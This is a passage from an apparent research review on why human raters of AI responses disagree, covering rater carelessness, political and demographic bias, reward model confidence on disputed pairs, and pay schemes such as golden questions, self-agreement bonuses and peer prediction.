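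The researchers also sometimes disagreed about the causes. Three of them independently classified 50 new disputed pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The test was strict, since two researchers matched only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. But even perfect agreement would show only that the researchers noticed the same differences, not that the raters had cared about them. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that explanations researchers add afterwards may not be the raters' real reasons.

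The researchers dropped pairs on which every preference was slight. This removed many of the cases where people had no real preference, but many weak disagreements remain. Both sides had strong preferences in only 74 of the 178 disputed pairs in MultiPref's test set. In the other 104, the raters on one side had only a slight preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated only 59% of slight preferences three days later. Nobody showed the MultiPref or HelpSteer2 raters the same pair again, so we don't know how many of the disputes would have lasted.

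*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of responses while labelling them. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, as one would expect if some disagreement came from careless reading. Raters who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses at least twice, which suggests they found the choice hard. Both explanations fit the data better than the idea that every dissenter read carefully and had a firm preference. However, careful readers may differ from others in ways besides care, so the link between re-reading and agreement doesn't prove that more reading would have changed anyone's label.

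*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) concludes instead that its raters had coherent but different priorities. Seven raters compared stories overall and on separate qualities, and they agreed so little that an average of five raters' judgements was unreliable. But six of the seven made overall choices that matched their choices on at least one quality well, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.83, and the qualities that mattered most varied from rater to rater.

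Random clicking on every question would not produce such a match, but a rater who quickly picked a favourite story and then gave it the better marks for several qualities would look just as consistent. A stronger test would check whether each rater's priorities stayed the same on a new set of stories weeks later.

### Reward models on disputed pairs

Ideally, a reward model would be less confident when raters disagree, whatever the cause of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every individual label. The table gives the average probability that the models assigned to the response they scored higher, on new pairs from MultiPref.

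| How raters had judged the pair | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Disputed | 80% | 66% |
| Disputed, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% |
| Most raters declared a tie | 66% | 58% |

The models were as confident about pairs that raters disagreed on as about pairs they agreed on. Training on every label lowered the models' confidence overall but didn't fix this lack of difference. Similarly, on HelpSteer2, the model trained on majority choices had an average confidence of 75% on agreed pairs and 72% on disputed ones.

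The researchers also tested whether small gaps between the two scores identified the disputed pairs. Given one disputed and one agreed pair, their ordinary reward models identified the disputed one 44–49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained models to predict both the average score and how much raters' scores would vary. These models identified the disputed pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and were no less accurate at predicting raters' choices. Another design, which predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues work on such models.

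No model could predict purely random lapses of attention from the text, so some of the disagreement must depend on the content. But as with the unstable harm scores, this could come from either satisficing on hard items or differences in values.

Language models that replace human raters have the same problem. One common judging method declared a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed about and 73% of the pairs they agreed about. When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, it chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who relied on this method would be taking a side in a dispute about safety without knowing that raters disagreed.

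### The same raters in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether disagreements between raters persist when the same people judge the same responses in a different format. They recruited 33 raters through a graduate computer science course, trained them for an hour, and had them judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with two raters per pair. In one format, raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, completed at a different time, they compared the two responses side by side and could say they had no preference. The researchers converted the separate scores into choices to compare the formats.

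| Comparison | Same choice | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, different formats | 60% | 0.50 |
| Two raters, both comparing side by side | 59% | 0.40 |
| Two raters, both scoring separately | 54% | 0.38 |

Raters matched their own choices in the other format barely more often than they matched another person's choices in the same format. If firm values had determined most choices, the difference would probably have been much larger. Kappa gives a somewhat larger gap because it penalizes a switch from A to B more than a switch from A to no preference. The comparison understates stable differences between raters, since changing the format probably lowers self-agreement. A fairer baseline would be agreement between two people using different formats.

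The items that raters disagreed on mostly changed with the format. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two raters' scores were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of separate scores and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 means the same items were ambiguous in both and chance would give roughly 0.11 to 0.15. The size of the disagreement on each item was also only weakly correlated between formats, at 0.2.

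Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task's design than on the item. Random lapses of attention would produce the same pattern, because they would affect different items each time. Lasting differences in values explain the pattern less well, because the same two people judged each item in both formats and should have disagreed both times if their values clashed. However, the scales cause some of the change, since a harsh rater and a lenient one can give a response very different scores and still both prefer it to the same alternative.

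Forcing a choice can also make raters who are nearly indifferent seem to disagree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian raters to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three raters judged each of the 107 prompts, which covered locally sensitive topics. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. If the raters had been asked to pick one winner, two who accepted the same responses could have chosen differently.

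The 79% is weaker evidence that the raters agreed about which responses were acceptable. They accepted 65% of responses overall, and people who accepted responses at random at that rate would produce the same result on about 80% of prompts. The percentage alone can't rule out random clicking, but the raters gave written reasons for their judgements, which makes it unlikely.

### Asking raters to check the reasons

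Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement by asking raters to review the reasons for their labels. They built VariErr, the dataset that Chew and colleagues later analysed. Four people first judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and gave reasons for their labels. They then reviewed everyone's reasons and marked whether each one made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

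For one item, raters judged whether the statement that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people implies that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One rater had answered both that it does and that the two sentences contradict each other. On review, all four raters, including this one, rejected the first answer and kept the second.

The raters still accepted 89% of their own reasons. Removing the other 11% raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So about a quarter of the shortfall from perfect agreement (0.15 out of 0.65) came from labels that the raters withdrew. Keeping only the reasons that most of the other raters accepted raised agreement to 0.69, but removing unpopular answers tends to raise agreement whether or not those answers are mistakes.

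The estimate of a quarter could be too high or too low. Some raters may have withdrawn a considered answer after reading a better argument. Others may have defended a careless answer because the reason sounded plausible, much as the people in Wu's experiment explained choices they had never made. The items were also unusually contentious, because the researchers drew them from a collection that earlier raters had disagreed on.

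Some of the remaining disagreement came from raters' stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that one of the four raters chose "neither" most often and another chose "contradicts" most often. These habits may reflect different standards for how much a sentence implies, which probably have little to do with politics or morals.

None of these studies ran the second round on preference labels, although it would be fairly easy to add. The raters for HelpSteer3-Preference wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues released a dataset in which 44% of the comparisons include reasons. A company could show raters those reasons a month later. It should probably also show them the two responses again and ask for a new choice, since a reason can sound convincing even when the choice was careless.

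### Agreement within groups

Another approach is to look for groups of raters whose members agree with one another but disagree with other groups. Each pair of responses in MultiPref has labels from two ordinary crowdworkers and two people whom the dataset's builders had screened as experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

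The 9.2% could come from random error rather than a real difference between experts and crowdworkers. Suppose all four raters share the same preference and each label independently departs from it between 18% and 19% of the time. Ignoring ties, the two groups would then choose opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where both were unanimous. To test for a real difference, one could form mixed groups, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and see whether they contradict each other less often, but Jha doesn't report that comparison.

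Another of Jha's results is evidence that close calls don't fully explain the disagreement. The groups' verdicts differed about as often when one model was much better than the other (51%) as when the two were closely matched (48%). But the quality gap between models is only a rough guide to how close any one pair of responses was, because a model that is better on average can still give a response about as good as the other model's.

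*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that estimates carelessness and group differences together. It is similar to the coin-flip model of inattention, but allows each group its own correct answer. The model assumes that attentive raters give their group's answer and inattentive raters follow a personal habit, such as always choosing the same option. It infers each group's answers and each rater's reliability from the labels. A rater's estimated reliability falls if they often depart from their own group's answers, but not if they agree with their group against the majority.

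The researchers first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true values. They created 150 raters, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and gave each of 500 items five labels. NUTMEG's estimates of the raters' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. Estimates from MACE, an older method that assumes one correct answer for everyone, had a correlation of 0.58. A company using MACE could therefore dismiss careful raters because their group disagrees with the majority.

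Recovering a small group's answers takes many more labels. When a group made up 30% of the raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its answers with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, more than 15 labels per item were necessary, which is far more than most preference datasets have.

The simulation also favoured NUTMEG because the simulated raters fit its assumptions. Everyone in a group had the same opinion, and the researchers knew each rater's group. In real data, a careful person whose taste differs from their group's would look careless. This would be a serious problem for preference labels if most disputes concern length and format, since there is little reason to expect people of the same age or sex to prefer responses of the same length.

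Results on real labels were mixed. Ivey and colleagues grouped raters by sex, age, race or education and trained classifiers on labels cleaned with NUTMEG. These classifiers predicted new raters' judgements of politeness better than classifiers trained on raw labels or on labels cleaned with MACE. NUTMEG made no significant difference for offensiveness. The researchers read the offensiveness examples and found that most were highly subjective, such as encouraging remarks that contained vulgar language. They concluded that judgements of these examples did not vary systematically between the demographic groups.

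## Studies of raters' politics and background

Ivey and colleagues found that raters' sex, age, race and education did little to help predict their judgements of offensiveness. Political views seem more likely to matter on contested material. This matters to political scientists, who rely on people (called coders) to label speeches, manifestos and news.

### Party names and political text

In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They randomly gave each statement one of four party names or no name, and the coders marked it as positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

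Coders judged statements more favourably under the name of the Greens and less favourably under that of the far-right Freedom Party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, reproduce the original estimates. By these, a statement that coders would call positive half the time without a name would get that label 72% of the time as a Green statement and 32% of the time as a Freedom Party one. The two centrist parties' names had no detectable effect. (The original abstract gives the opposite direction for the far-right party, apparently by mistake.)

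The effect is large, but it is not evidence about the coders' own politics. The coders relied on what they knew about the parties, especially when a statement was ambiguous, and a Green voter and a Freedom Party voter could make the same inference. That inference may be sensible, since "a modern and objective immigration policy" could mean different things from different parties. It may also be satisficing, because a party name is quicker to judge than a sentence, but the coders would share the resulting bias either way.

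Replacing the coders with language models doesn't remove the bias. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements to four models from OpenAI and Meta, all now outdated. The Freedom Party's name made a negative label 17 percentage points more likely, and the centrist parties' names also affected the models' labels. Instructing the models to ignore party names didn't remove the effect.

In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) tested how people's own politics affect their interpretation of political sentences. They recruited 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States to read sentences about immigration, the environment, tax and foreign policy. Some sentences stated a party's position, for example that immigration should be more difficult. Others only hinted at one, for example that many immigrants are crossing the border. Some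 versions named the party, and others called it "X". The researchers asked participants what position each sentence gave the party, and measured how far each participant stood from that party on a 0–10 left–right scale.

Ideological distance had almost no effect overall. In the Netherlands, each point of distance changed the chance of a correct answer by 0.2 percentage points, so the full ten points would change it by 2 percentage points. In the United States, ideological distance had no detectable effect.

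Ideology mattered more on the vague sentences, but the direction of its effect varied. Dutch participants far from the party were about 10 points more likely than those close to it to say, correctly, that the sentence took no position. In the United States, under a looser standard that accepted reasonable guesses, distance from the party lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Vagueness itself lowered accuracy far more, by about 45 points when the sentence named the party and by 30 when it didn't.

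No single issue drove these results. Hiding the party's name made people slightly less likely to read a position into the vague sentences overall (80%, against 85% when it was shown), but more likely to read one into a sentence about immigration. There was also no bias on three other measures of ideology, despite the abstract's warning that ideology can interfere with coding. Ambiguity explains most of the errors in this experiment.

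*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025), by contrast, found that coders' gender and political identity were associated with significantly different labels on a range of tasks involving images from the United States and texts from the Netherlands. The two results are compatible because statistical significance depends on the number of labels as well as the size of the difference. With 10,000 independent labels from each group, a gap of 1.4 percentage points would be significant.

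These experiments probably understate the role of values in preference labels. Raters mostly judged what a text says, and two people with opposite politics can agree that a sentence opposes immigration. Choosing the better of two responses leaves much more room for the rater's own views.

### Group differences in ratings of AI responses

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge AI responses. Each person scored five responses for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (how well the response recognised the user's feelings). All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from an uncensored model that the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy. If raters' politics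 affects how they score AI responses, the effect should appear with material like this.

The researchers report group differences as percentages, such as men finding responses 18% less toxic than women did. These are most likely changes in odds, which is what their statistical method estimates. The last column of the table converts each one into the share of the group that would give a response a high score, assuming half of the comparison group would.

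| Groups compared | Quality rated | Reported difference | High scores, if 50% in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
| Men with women | Stereotyping | 20.9% lower | 44% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Sensitivity | 27.9% higher | 56% |
| Black with White raters | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |
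| Black with White raters | Sensitivity | 58% higher | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower | 37% |

So a gap of about 28% between conservatives and liberals means roughly six more people in a hundred give a high score. The result for emotional awareness is also uncertain, because it passed only the weakest significance threshold and the researchers tested dozens of group differences.

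Raters' politics had no significant effect on their ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness. But the study included only 98 people who called themselves conservative, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Agreement within each political group was low. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. If politics determined most ratings, raters with the same politics would have agreed far more often.

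These differences may matter even less when raters choose between two responses, because a group's general generosity drops out of a comparison.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models 30 political questions, on topics such as transgender rights, school vouchers and the death penalty, and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger lean, but the two sides usually agreed on its direction.

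In his essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall also reports that Republicans gave higher ratings to Republican-slanted answers than Democrats and independents did, and that Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones. But all three groups rated unslanted answers highest, by a wide margin. Most conservatives would therefore probably prefer the balanced response about voter identification to the one that mainly argues for it.

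This agreement could be partly an illusion if people see an answer as unslanted because they agree with it. Some of their apparent preference for neutrality would then be a preference for their own views. The partisan gap could also be misleading if some people rate their own side's answers highly out of loyalty. Experiments that pay for accuracy can test this.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

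Small differences between raters could still change a model. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

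Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the gap between the models trained on men's and women's ratings. Using a majority vote instead of individual ratings shrank that reduction by 8 points, so how the labels were combined mattered more than whether men or women supplied them.

The 5-point gap in emotional awareness between the liberal and conservative models is large by the same standard, since training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by about 8 points and the gap is more than half of that. The comparison is rough because the group models were trained on fewer ratings.

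The models could also differ because one group rated less carefully, since a model learns less from noisier labels. This is unlikely to explain the gender gap, because women agreed with each other as much as men did (alpha was 0.38 for both groups). It might still explain the political gap, since conservatives agreed with each other slightly less than liberals did, at least on toxicity.

### How well background predicts a rater's labels

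A difference between groups can be real but of little use for predicting what any one person will choose. To measure how useful it is, researchers need datasets that record who the raters were, such as PRISM, whose repeated scores Ghafouri and colleagues analysed. PRISM's raters scored responses in their own conversations, so a difference between groups may come from what each group asked the chatbot. DICES avoids this problem because 104 people each judged the safety of nearly all of the same 350 conversations.

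In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined DICES with four datasets in which people rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment. They trained three versions of a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each rater's labels. The first received only the text, the second also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and the third received the text and an ID number for the rater.

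For raters who also appeared in the training data, the four attributes improved predictions slightly and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the ID number made no substantial difference. For new raters, the attributes hardly helped.

Most of the small improvement in predictions from using raters' attributes came from raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique, so for them the attributes worked like an ID number. Predictions didn't improve consistently for people with common profiles, as they should have if the model had learned how groups such as young women with degrees judge politeness.

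The four attributes did not include politics. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analyzed politics and up to 18 other rater characteristics in four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive comments. Its statistical model gives each rater and each comment its own baseline. In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself.

Earlier research on one of these two datasets found demographic differences. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the effects disappeared because their model gives each rater a separate baseline. The dataset has about 13,000 labels from 262 raters, or about 50 each. A few unusually strict women could make women in general look strict if an analysis treated these labels as independent. If a tenth of the variance comes from raters' general strictness, the correct margin of error for a difference between groups is about 2.4 times as wide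 as that analysis would give.

Some characteristics affected ratings in combination with other characteristics or with the content of the comment. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In another, women gave higher toxicity ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. Averaging over all ages or all comments would hide such effects.

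These combinations are less reliable than they look. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of one dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. One apparent effect of religion arose because Hindu raters happened to see more comments with slang, misspellings and foreign characters. The method can also miss real effects, because it is designed to shrink small and uncertain ones towards zero.

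In one dataset, direct questions about values predicted ratings better than demographics did. People who said they cared more about protecting others from harm rated comments differently, and the difference appeared in both halves of the raters. In the fourth dataset, the best predictors were opinions about the comment itself, such as whether the site should remove it. Asking whether a comment should be removed is almost the same as asking whether it is toxic, so this result adds little.

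Other studies also find that raters' background explains little. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Hu and Collier that background accounts for less than 10% of the variance in labels. It also compares three language models' labels with people's on four tasks. Raters' gender, race and education made little difference to how often the models' labels matched theirs. How much people disagreed about an item predicted those matches far better.

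Raters' demographics can explain little of the overall variance in labels and still have a large effect on particular items. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in labels of sexism in tweets to the tweets themselves, leaving 8% for demographics and random error together. Yet Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of White raters of calling a tweet sexist. At that ratio, if 50% of White raters called a tweet sexist, 85% of Black raters would, but if 99% of White raters did, 99.8% of Black raters would. Most tweets were presumably clear cases, where even a large difference in odds changes few labels.

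(The 92% is probably too high. By the usual formula, it implies that two raters would agree on about 88% of tweets, but the majority verdicts of men and women matched on only 74%.)

### Why individual values can still be strong

Weak prediction from politics or background, whether of raters' labels or of their inconsistency, doesn't mean that raters have weak values. Suppose a pair of responses divides a pool with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. Every rater has a firm preference and would give the same label next month. Among liberals 60% prefer A, and among conservatives 40% do. Stable preferences then explain all of the variation in the labels, but party explains only 4% of it. (Scoring A as +1 and B as −1, the group averages are 0.2 and −0.2, and 0.2² is 0.04.)

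The experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues supports this possibility. The ID numbers helped because individual raters behaved consistently in ways that their demographics didn't reveal. Whether a person tolerates swearing or likes formal prose may depend on experiences and habits that no questionnaire records.

But a rater's ID number also helps a model predict habits, such as marking everything as neutral or avoiding the ends of the scale. These results are therefore good evidence that raters differ in stable ways, but much weaker evidence that the differences reflect what the raters want.

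### How much preference data is political

Politics can cause a large share of labelling errors only if many pairs raise political or moral questions. No reliable count of such pairs exists for the data AI companies use now, but the disputed pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues classified allow a rough estimate for two public datasets.

Disputes involving safety or refusals make up about 8–16% of all pairs in MultiPref and 1% or less in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out political pairs on which raters agreed and any moral disputes that the researchers attributed to other causes. They also include some safety disputes that have little to do with politics.

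Hall and his co-authors estimate that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics. This estimate doesn't measure what share of questions are political, because someone who asks about an election once may ask a hundred questions about other subjects.

Suppose that 10% of pairs are political and that raters' politics cause a fifth of the labels on those pairs to break the developer's rule. These errors make up 2% of all labels. If a quarter of all labels are wrong, politics accounts for only 8% of the errors, and a company that wants to reduce its overall error rate should address other causes first. But the answers a user gets about abortion or immigration depend mainly on the labels for those topics, and one in five of those labels is wrong for political reasons.

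This calculation covers ideology only in the narrow sense and leaves out stable tastes in length, format and tone.

### A lean in the pool

Small political effects become more serious when the pool of raters leans to one side. Take the same pair, where 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives choose A. If the model's users are evenly divided between the two groups, they split 50–50. In a pool that is 80% liberal, A gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the labels. A majority of 101 raters from this pool would choose A about 89% of the time, even though party explains only 4% of the variation in a balanced pool.

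A lean of 6 points is smaller than the random error in most labels. But random errors tend to cancel across pairs, while a political lean favours the same side on every pair about the same issue. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs could therefore learn the lean as a general rule.

Actual rater pools are politically unbalanced. Ali and colleagues aimed for political balance, but only 19% of their raters called themselves conservative or rather conservative. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, strong Democrats outnumbered strong Republicans on MTurk by about two to one, before and after filtering. Van der Velden and colleagues point out that many reference labels in political science come from a few people who study or work at universities. They warn that a politically skewed team could produce biased labels, even though they found little effect of ideology on individual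 answers.

How much a rater pool's political imbalance shifts the results depends on the size of the imbalance and how differently the groups choose. CloudResearch's filter for careless workers lowered the Democratic vote share among MTurk respondents by 12 points. If Democrats were 20 points more likely than everyone else to choose response A, that filter would lower A's share by 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 points. This could change which response wins on an evenly divided political question, but would hardly matter on a pair where 80% of people choose the same response.

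## Experiments that pay raters for better work

If low effort causes most bad labels, paying raters for accuracy should remove most of them. Errors that remain despite a generous bonus need another explanation. They could come from differences in values, but also from a lack of skill or a bias that nearly everyone shares.

### Bonuses on crowdsourcing platforms

Early experiments on MTurk gave contradictory results, which Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) set out to explain in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. Mason and Watts had found in 2009 that higher pay led workers to complete more tasks but not to do them better. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them.

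Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen incentive schemes in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), and most made little difference. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on how well they predicted other workers' answers. But the bonuses for good work were only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent fee.

In their main experiment, Ho and colleagues paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers offered no bonus. In a second experiment with new workers, the difference was 1.2. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect.

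Giving everyone the extra dollar, regardless of the quality of their work, also raised the number of mistakes they found by 1.3. This cost $1.50 per worker, compared with $0.97 for the performance bonus. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers expect employers to reject bad work, so a higher fee gives them more to lose. Workers who knew they would receive the basic fee for finding a single mistake caught 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without that guarantee. A labelling project that pays for every completed label may therefore encourage some of the careless work it later has to filter out.

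The $1 bonus didn't help on every task.

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling mistakes | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes per minute | 1.3 more found |
| Judging whether 20 pairs of images were identical | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per minute | More pairs correct |
| Copying out handwriting | No | None overall, and at most a small gain on the harder of two images |
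| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | No | None |

Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work when extra effort can improve the result. Workers without a bonus already copied 95% of the handwritten words correctly, which left little room for improvement. They transcribed only 75% of the spoken words correctly, which left more room, but a bonus doesn't help someone understand an accent they can't make out. Four tasks are too few to establish the rule, and people who take longer may differ in other ways from people who hurry.

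The gains were also modest where bonuses did work. Finding 1.3 more mistakes out of 20 is an improvement of 6.5 percentage points. Low effort caused at least that many errors, because a dollar may not have been enough to get anyone's full attention.

### A month's income for a correct answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether much larger sums would change the result. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong in predictable ways. The students first answered two questions with no bonus at stake. They then answered two more with a randomly assigned bonus at stake, either the standard amount of about $1.30 or about $130, more than the median student's monthly income.

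One set of problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have an obvious but wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10. In another set, participants estimated how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer when only 1% of the women screened have it. The answer is about 8%, and people usually guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is. In a third set, participants chose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds.

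| Problem | Time, standard bonus | Time, high bonus | Correct, standard bonus | Correct, high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 seconds | 213 seconds | 38% | 48% |
| Rare conditions, in percentages | 303 seconds | 445 seconds | 11% | 8% |
| Rare conditions, in counts of people | 369 seconds | 560 seconds | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule about numbers and colours | 175 seconds | 227 seconds | 19% | 14% |
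| Card rule about the drinking age | 106 seconds | 135 seconds | 59% | 62% |

Students spent about 40% longer on the problems when the bonus was high, so the money increased effort. But only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. On a fourth kind of problem, students' estimates leaned just as strongly towards an irrelevant number they had seen first under the high bonus as under the low one. The results surprised a group of 68 economists and Harvard students, who had predicted, on average, that the high bonus would improve performance by about 25%.

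Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people reject a tempting first answer but doesn't help when they don't know how to find the right one. If the same is true of preference labeling, a bonus might get a rater to look past an impressive opening paragraph, but it wouldn't help them find a subtle error in a proof.

The experiment also weakens the argument that errors which persist despite high pay must reflect rater values. People don't ignore the rarity of a disease because of their values, yet these errors mostly went in one direction and persisted even with a bonus worth a month's income. Errors in preference labels that persist despite high pay could be of the same kind.

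### Rewarding labels that have no answer key

Few experiments have varied raters' pay for preference labels. In the golden-question experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues, raters could earn a bonus whichever type of check they saw. There was no comparison group without a bonus, so the results can't show whether the money improved anyone's labels.

Paying raters for better work is hard mainly because most pairs have no correct answer to reward. A company can't easily judge raters by the quality of the trained model either. The model learns from many people's labels, often mixed with AI-generated data, so nobody can trace its performance back to one person's effort.

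Checking a rater's labels against an expert's is expensive, because the expert has to inspect hundreds of examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could hire the expert to do the labelling instead.

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of human–AI decisions, warns that a large bonus may not improve people's work and that much depends on how performance is measured. It suggests paying for in-depth explanations in studies where people's reasoning matters. But Wu's choice-swapping experiment suggests that a company that pays for detailed reasons with preference labels may get them from raters who still don't label carefully.

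### Bonuses for golden questions

The simplest scheme mixes golden questions, which have known answers, into a rater's ordinary work and pays a bonus for answering enough of them correctly. This rewards raters for reading the pairs, and only the golden questions need an answer key.

However, golden questions are easy by design, so a rater can earn the bonus with less effort than ordinary pairs require. Suppose a company inserts 20 golden questions that attentive raters answer correctly 99% of the time, and pays a bonus for at least 18 correct answers. Under the coin-flip model of inattention, a rater who ignores 30% of pairs would earn the bonus about 37% of the time, so the bonus would discourage ignoring pairs. But under the model in which low effort shrinks the difference between the two scores, a rater who skims every pair with θ = 0.7 would earn it 96% of the time, so it would do little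 to discourage skimming.

Raters can also share the answers or ask a chatbot. If the questions touch on values, the scheme pays raters to guess what the company thinks. A conservative who suspects that a pair about voter identification is a golden question has a reason to choose the response the company would prefer over the one they prefer themselves, and the company would record that change as an improvement in accuracy.

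### Bonuses for self-agreement

To avoid imposing the company's answers, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose paying raters for agreeing with themselves. The company repeats some pairs later in a rater's work, counts how often the two labels match, and bases the bonus on the result. They model the chance of a match as

P(same label twice) = 1/2 + θ(1 − δ)/2

As before, θ is the share of pairs that the rater judges properly. The new term, δ (delta), measures how much attentive raters waver. They always repeat their labels when δ is 0 and repeat them only half the time when δ is 1. With δ = 0.02, a rater who judges 95% of pairs properly would repeat 97% of labels, and one who judges 80% properly would repeat 89%. A company could tell these two raters apart with a moderate number of repeated pairs.

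Liu, Wang and colleagues use δ = 0.02 in their main simulations, which may be far too optimistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If all of them were attentive both times, δ would be 0.64. The two raters would then repeat 67% and 64% of their labels, and the company would need roughly 25 times as many repeats to tell them apart. The true value is probably between 0.02 and 0.64, since some of those people may have been careless.

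A self-agreement bonus has the advantage of not penalising unusual opinions. A rater who always prefers short answers can earn as much as one who always prefers long ones.

But a rater who always picks the longer response without reading either one can earn just as much, because their choices are perfectly consistent. Paying for consistency could even encourage such habits, since a careful rater loses money by changing their mind about a close pair. Adding golden questions in which the longer answer is plainly worse would catch raters who choose by length, but not those who use a rule the company hasn't thought of.

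### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their labels compare with other people's. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains why the obvious version, paying for every match, can go wrong.

Suppose two careful raters each choose the longer response on 80 of 100 pairs, and that they both choose it on 68 pairs and both choose the shorter one on 8. They match on 76 pairs. A rater who always chooses the longer response without reading would match either of them on 80, and so would earn more.

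A method called correlated agreement subtracts the matches that would happen by chance. For each pair, the company pays a rater if their label matches another rater's label on the same pair, and deducts money if it matches that other rater's label on a different pair. Labels on unrelated pairs can match only through general habits, such as usually choosing the longer response.

| Rater's strategy | Matches on the same pair | Matches on different pairs | Score |
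|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 76% | 68% | 8 |
| Always chooses the longer response | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Labels at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

At 10 cents a point, the honest rater would earn 80 cents and the other two nothing.

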